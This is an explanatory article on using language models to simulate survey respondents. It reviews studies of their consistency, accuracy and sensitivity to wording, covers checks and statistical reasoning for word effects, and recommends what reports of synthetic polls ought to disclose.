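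Simulations can be stable without being accurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break research blog, 2026) describes how Jahn and colleagues ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They gave it to three samples of people and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. When a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, the average pass rate for consistency between waves was 0.59. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, close to the 0.87 for people. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions.

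Simulated opinions can also start out plausible and then change in the wrong way. In 2019, 526 American voters answered a survey, received balanced briefings on policy, took part in organised discussions and answered again. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gave the same questions and briefings to personas built from these voters. On five questions about supporters of the other party, the voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's personas reproduced the voters' opinions before the briefing but became 0.50 points more hostile after it. Hostility fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and hardly changed with DeepSeek V3.

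The comparison isn't quite even, because the people also talked to each other and the models only read. The placebo results also make the size of the changes hard to interpret. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both models tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini. More than half of Gemini's 1.36-point fall might therefore have happened after reading almost anything. A general effect of reading doesn't explain GPT-5.1's result, because it moved the wrong way only when the text was about policy.

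### Is sensitivity to wording a fault?

Some critics think sensitivity to wording disqualifies simulated polls. Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, had ChatGPT play different Americans and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a large election survey. But the answers varied less than people's, and they shifted with small changes to the prompt and over three months.

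In practice, a client could cheaply try a hundred wordings and publish the most convenient result. Wording also affects human polls, which remain in use, but we can learn about the public from how a loaded word changes people's answers. If a typo changes a model's answers, we learn only about the model.

Others think a model should be sensitive to wording in the same way people are. It is one of the best-documented facts about American opinion that people answer differently when asked about "welfare" than about "assistance to the poor", and a simulated American public should reproduce that difference. This is a good argument where there are human answers to compare against. Without them, we can only guess whether a drop in support when a question uses the word "mandate" is realistic.

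A more moderate view is that simulation is useful for pilots and other exploratory work if someone checks it. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that researchers at Prolific, a survey platform, reached this conclusion after trying to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans. *Answering the persona, not the person* supports using simulated respondents to pretest questionnaires and compare broad groups, but not to stand in for individuals. Each of its 14,000 simulated Europeans was modelled on a real person. The simulated answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with that real person's answer.

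This last view fits the evidence best, but errors in a pilot can still do harm. Suppose a company simulates reactions to ten slogans and tests only the top three on people. If the public's favourite was among the other seven, the company won't learn this from the human survey. Adding one or two of the rejected slogans, chosen at random, to that survey would give the company some chance of noticing the mistake.

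### How accurate simulated polls have been

Aaron Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that when Pew Research Center tested surveys of digital twins, which are simulated respondents modelled on particular real people, they estimated the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Pew also objects in principle because it considers speaking to the public essential to measuring public opinion, which would make even a perfect simulation only a forecast of a poll.

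Many tests use old surveys, whose results a model may have read during training. The survey firm Verasight avoided this by simulating the 2026 Senate elections five weeks before they took place. It created 1,000 personas in each of 14 states and had GPT-6 Sol estimate how likely each one was to vote for each party. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares the results with polling averages from the same day:

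| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is one party's lead over the other, so an 8.3-point error in the margin is an error of about 4 points in each party's share. The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Its square is the square of the average lean plus the variation around that lean, so anyone can work out how each method would have done without its lean:

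$$\sqrt{8.3^2-5.7^2}\approx 6.0,\qquad \sqrt{6.4^2-3.8^2}\approx 5.1$$

The gap between the two methods shrinks from 1.9 points to about 0.9. The simulation was therefore relatively better at comparing races than at estimating the result in each one. Some of its accuracy may come from the personas, which Verasight had calibrated to the 2024 election results, rather than from the model. Fourteen races in a single year are too few to settle which method is better.

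Elections are probably a favourable subject for simulation, because a person's party strongly predicts their vote. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people wanted in Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. A question about a flu-shot rule for hospital staff is closer to that second group.

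Simulated figures are less accurate for subgroups than for the whole country. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the firm's first simulation came within 4 points of the human survey results on familiar political questions, but its errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of the subgroup error is noise in the human survey, because the standard error for a group of 50 people is about 7 points near an even split.

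Simulations can overstate or understate the differences between groups. Pew's digital twins overstated them. Verasight's simulated voters understated them but mostly got the direction right (the correlation with a large voter poll was 0.79). The way a tester collects answers could contribute to these errors. If 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a law, a model that always gives each persona's most likely answer would show support of 100 percent and zero. Verasight instead collected probabilities, which can preserve a mild lean.

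The most favourable result comes from a study led by the London School of Economics. According to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*, the study surveyed 7,755 people through seven sampling services and found that AI-supported polling can fall within the range of their results. Human samples also disagree with each other. But the services included samples recruited from Facebook and Instagram, and falling between the highest and lowest of seven results is easier than matching the best one.

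Several of these organisations have a commercial interest in the answer. Verasight and Prolific sell access to human respondents, and Electric Twin, which supported the London study, sells synthetic data. In each case, the study's results favoured what the company sells. Verasight's Senate test is still fairly strong evidence, because the firm finalised its forecasts before the votes and anyone can compare them with the results.

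### Ask for the whole distribution

A tester can ask a model to estimate how a group's answers would be distributed instead of simulating individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using GPT-4o mini to predict answers to 84 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each group and question, they either had the model answer 20 times as a member of the group or asked it once for the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

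Asking the model for percentages came closer to the human distribution than simulating individuals did in 77.3 percent of the 1,680 cases. It also brought the average opinion closer by 10.4 percent of the scale, or about 10 points of support on a yes-or-no question. The simulated individuals varied far too little, and in many cases all 20 gave the same answer. They were more accurate than the percentages mainly where the real group was close to unanimous. Prolific's researchers similarly found that individual demographic personas tripled the error compared with asking for an aggregate.

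The simulated individuals in Gong and colleagues' test had only three traits, and all 20 in a group had the same three. Two hundred detailed personas would probably give more varied answers. The survey results were also published before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may have included summaries of them. The better method still missed a group's average opinion by an average of 14.7 percent of the scale, which isn't accurate by a pollster's standards.

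Gong and colleagues also tried to predict the model's errors from the question and the group alone. For the percentages, their predictions explained about half of the variation in overall error on new questions, but only about a quarter in how far the average opinion was off. For simulated individuals, the predictions were worse than assuming the same error everywhere.

To run the same wording test with this method, the tester asks what percentage of a group would support a "mandate" and, in a new conversation, what percentage would support a "requirement". The difference between the two percentages is the model's forecast of how the word affects people, which may differ from how the word changes the answers of simulated individuals. Simulated individuals are still useful for follow-up questions, such as why a nurse opposes the law.

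### Two cheap checks before a human survey

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose two checks that need little or no human data. The first is whether a model's "average" person is consistent with its groups. If a population consists of two groups, its average must lie between theirs:

$$\mu_{\text{avg}}=q\,\mu_1+(1-q)\,\mu_2,\qquad 0\le q\le 1$$

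Here $q$ is the share of the population in group 1. The weak version of the check requires only that the overall average falls between the two groups' averages on most questions. The strong version requires the same $q$ to fit every question on a topic. Suppose a model puts support for the flu-shot rule at 78 percent among Democrats, 42 percent among Republicans and 60 percent among all supporters of the two parties, which implies that half of them are Democrats. For a similar rule about measles shots, it gives 80, 60 and 62 percent for the same three groups, which implies that a tenth are Democrats. Both sets of answers pass the weak check, but together they fail the strong one because they imply different values of $q$ for the same population.

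Neumann and colleagues had models rate the harm of various claims as men, as women and as an average person, across 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. Only 12 combinations passed the weak check when it required the average person's rating to fall between the men's and women's ratings on 80 percent of claims, and 19 passed the strong check.

However, the weak check can be unfair to a model that gives men and women identical opinions. Random variation then determines which of the three averages falls in the middle, so the "average" person lands there only a third of the time. Several of the models showed very small gender gaps. The strong check is more convincing because it compares the results with random draws from a real mixture of the two groups' answers. Neumann and colleagues consider the weak check sufficient for exploratory work and recommend the strong one when the stakes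 are high.

Their second check uses cases where the tester already knows roughly what to expect. Men and women should agree that a claim like "A circle is round" is harmless, but differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. The GPT-3.5 versions tended to exaggerate gender differences, while newer models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini tended to understate them on divisive topics. Some failures were slight. GPT-5 mini failed on the harmless claims over a gap of 0.11 points on a six-point scale, so a tester should decide beforehand how large a gap matters.

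Both checks also apply to the flu-vaccine test. If each group's share of the population is fixed, the word's effect on the whole population must lie between its effects on the groups. If the word lowers simulated support by 3 points among Democrats, 6 among Republicans and 12 among supporters of the two parties combined, the results are inconsistent, unless chance explains the difference. For the second check, Democratic and Republican personas should agree that surgeons must wash their hands and disagree about Covid vaccine rules.

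A model that fails badly isn't worth an expensive comparison with people. One that passes could still overstate support for everything by 20 points.

### Which claims survive

The table below assumes that the user can tolerate an error of about 5 points in estimated support. A word effect is small if its whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, and a paraphrase spread is small if the standard deviation across templates is well below 5. The human benchmark counts as known if a split ballot has measured it and the model's word effect is compatible with the result.

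| Word effect | Paraphrase spread | Human benchmark | Level of support | Ranking of policies | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Known | Yes, if levels matched on similar questions | Yes | Direction, and size if checked by group |
| Small | Large | Known | Same condition, averaged over many templates | If most templates agree | Direction, if most templates agree |
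| Large | Small | Known | Same condition, separately for each word | If both words agree | Direction, if both words agree |
| Large | Large | Known | Both of the limits above | If both words and most templates agree | Direction, if both words and most templates agree |
| Small | Small | Unknown | No | Tentative | Tentative direction |
| Small | Large | Unknown | No | Tentative, if most templates agree | Tentative direction, if most templates agree |
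| Large | Small | Unknown | No | Tentative, if both words agree | Tentative direction, if both words agree |
| Large | Large | Unknown | No | Tentative, if both words and nearly all templates agree | No |

If the model's word effect clearly differs from people's, the model must be wrong about how people answer at least one of the wordings, so the tester should use the "unknown" rows.

A simulated level of support, such as "60 percent of Americans support the law", can never be trusted without human data. The wording test compares the model only with itself, so it can't detect an error that affects every template equally. The split ballot measures people's support for the flu-vaccine rule directly, so the simulation isn't needed for that question. The human data is more useful for judging the model's answers to related questions that people haven't answered, such as one about a flu-shot rule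 for care homes.

Rankings are more robust, because an error that affects all policies equally cancels out. If a model overstates support for every health rule by 15 points, it still puts them in the right order. But real errors vary from question to question. If they typically vary by 6 points and are independent, the difference between two policies has a typical error of about 8.5 points ($6\sqrt2$). A simulated lead of 5 points means very little, while one of 25 points is probably real. All the policies should also use the same key word, since otherwise one could rank higher just because it is called a "requirement" and the other a "mandate".

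To assess a difference between groups, the tester needs to measure the word's effect in each group. For example, if "mandate" lowers support by 1 point among Democratic personas and 13 among Republican ones, a 20-point gap between the parties with "requirement" becomes a 32-point gap with "mandate". The finding that Democratic personas are more supportive holds with either word, but the size of the gap depends on which word is used.

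The earlier numerical example belongs in the last row because its word effect and paraphrase spread were both large and it had no human benchmark. It doesn't support any claim about how many people favour the law. At most, it could suggest that the law is less popular than some other policy that scored much higher with both words and nearly every template.

### Why more paraphrases don't remove the word effect

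Averaging over many paraphrases is a good remedy for a large paraphrase spread, and it is tempting to think that it also removes the influence of a loaded word. It doesn't if every paraphrase contains the word. Let $\theta$ be average support with "requirement", $w$ the change that "mandate" causes, and $t_j$ the amount by which template $j$ differs from the average template. With $M$ templates that all say "mandate", the average is

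$$\bar y=\theta+w+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}t_j$$

The differences between templates tend to cancel out as $M$ grows, so the last term shrinks towards zero. The word effect $w$ is the same in every template, so it stays in the average. With a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the standard error of the average is about 2 points for 8 templates and 0.6 for 100. Using 100 templates would make the average more precise, but it would still be 7 points below the average for "requirement".

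Using both words equally often doesn't produce a neutral answer either. In the numerical example it would give 56 percent, the average of 59.5 and 52.5. Adding "rule" or "obligation" as a third word would change the average again, and there is no principled way to choose which words to include. Reporting the result for each word separately is better. If the real law or ballot question will say "mandate", the result for that word is the one to emphasise.

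Averaging over several models has the same weakness when the word shifts all their answers in the same direction, as loaded terms did with all ten models in POLI-SHIFT.

### What a report should disclose

AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* warns that pollsters may present synthetic answers to the public as if they came from people. The first thing to disclose is therefore that they didn't, and this belongs next to the headline figure. The rest can go in a methods note:

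- the model's full version name, the dates of the requests, and the settings, including the temperature and whether the model reasoned before answering
- every question in full, with all templates and key words, including any that the tester dropped and why
- the source of the personas, their exact text and their number
- the answer options, their order, and the number of repeats
- refusals and unreadable replies for each key word
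- the word effect with its interval, the paraphrase spread and the placebo result
- the word effect in each group that the report compares
- the human benchmark, with its date, sample size and question, or a statement that none exists
- how far the model's levels were from people's on similar questions, including the worst miss
- the prediction registered beforehand, and all other word pairs and models that the tester tried
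- who paid for the work, and whether they sell human or simulated surveys

A simulated poll shouldn't be reported with an ordinary margin of error. For 8,000 answers, the usual formula gives about 1 point, but that covers only the randomness in the model's answers, not the much larger uncertainty about whether people would answer the same way.

For the flu-vaccine example, a short notice beside the result could read:

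> A language model, not real people, answered this survey, playing the roles of 200 people described to it. It supported the law 59.5% of the time when the question used the word "requirement" and 52.5% of the time when it used "mandate". With "requirement", support ranged from 48% to 65% depending on how we phrased the rest of the question. We have not compared these answers with a survey of real people, so they do not show how many people support the law.
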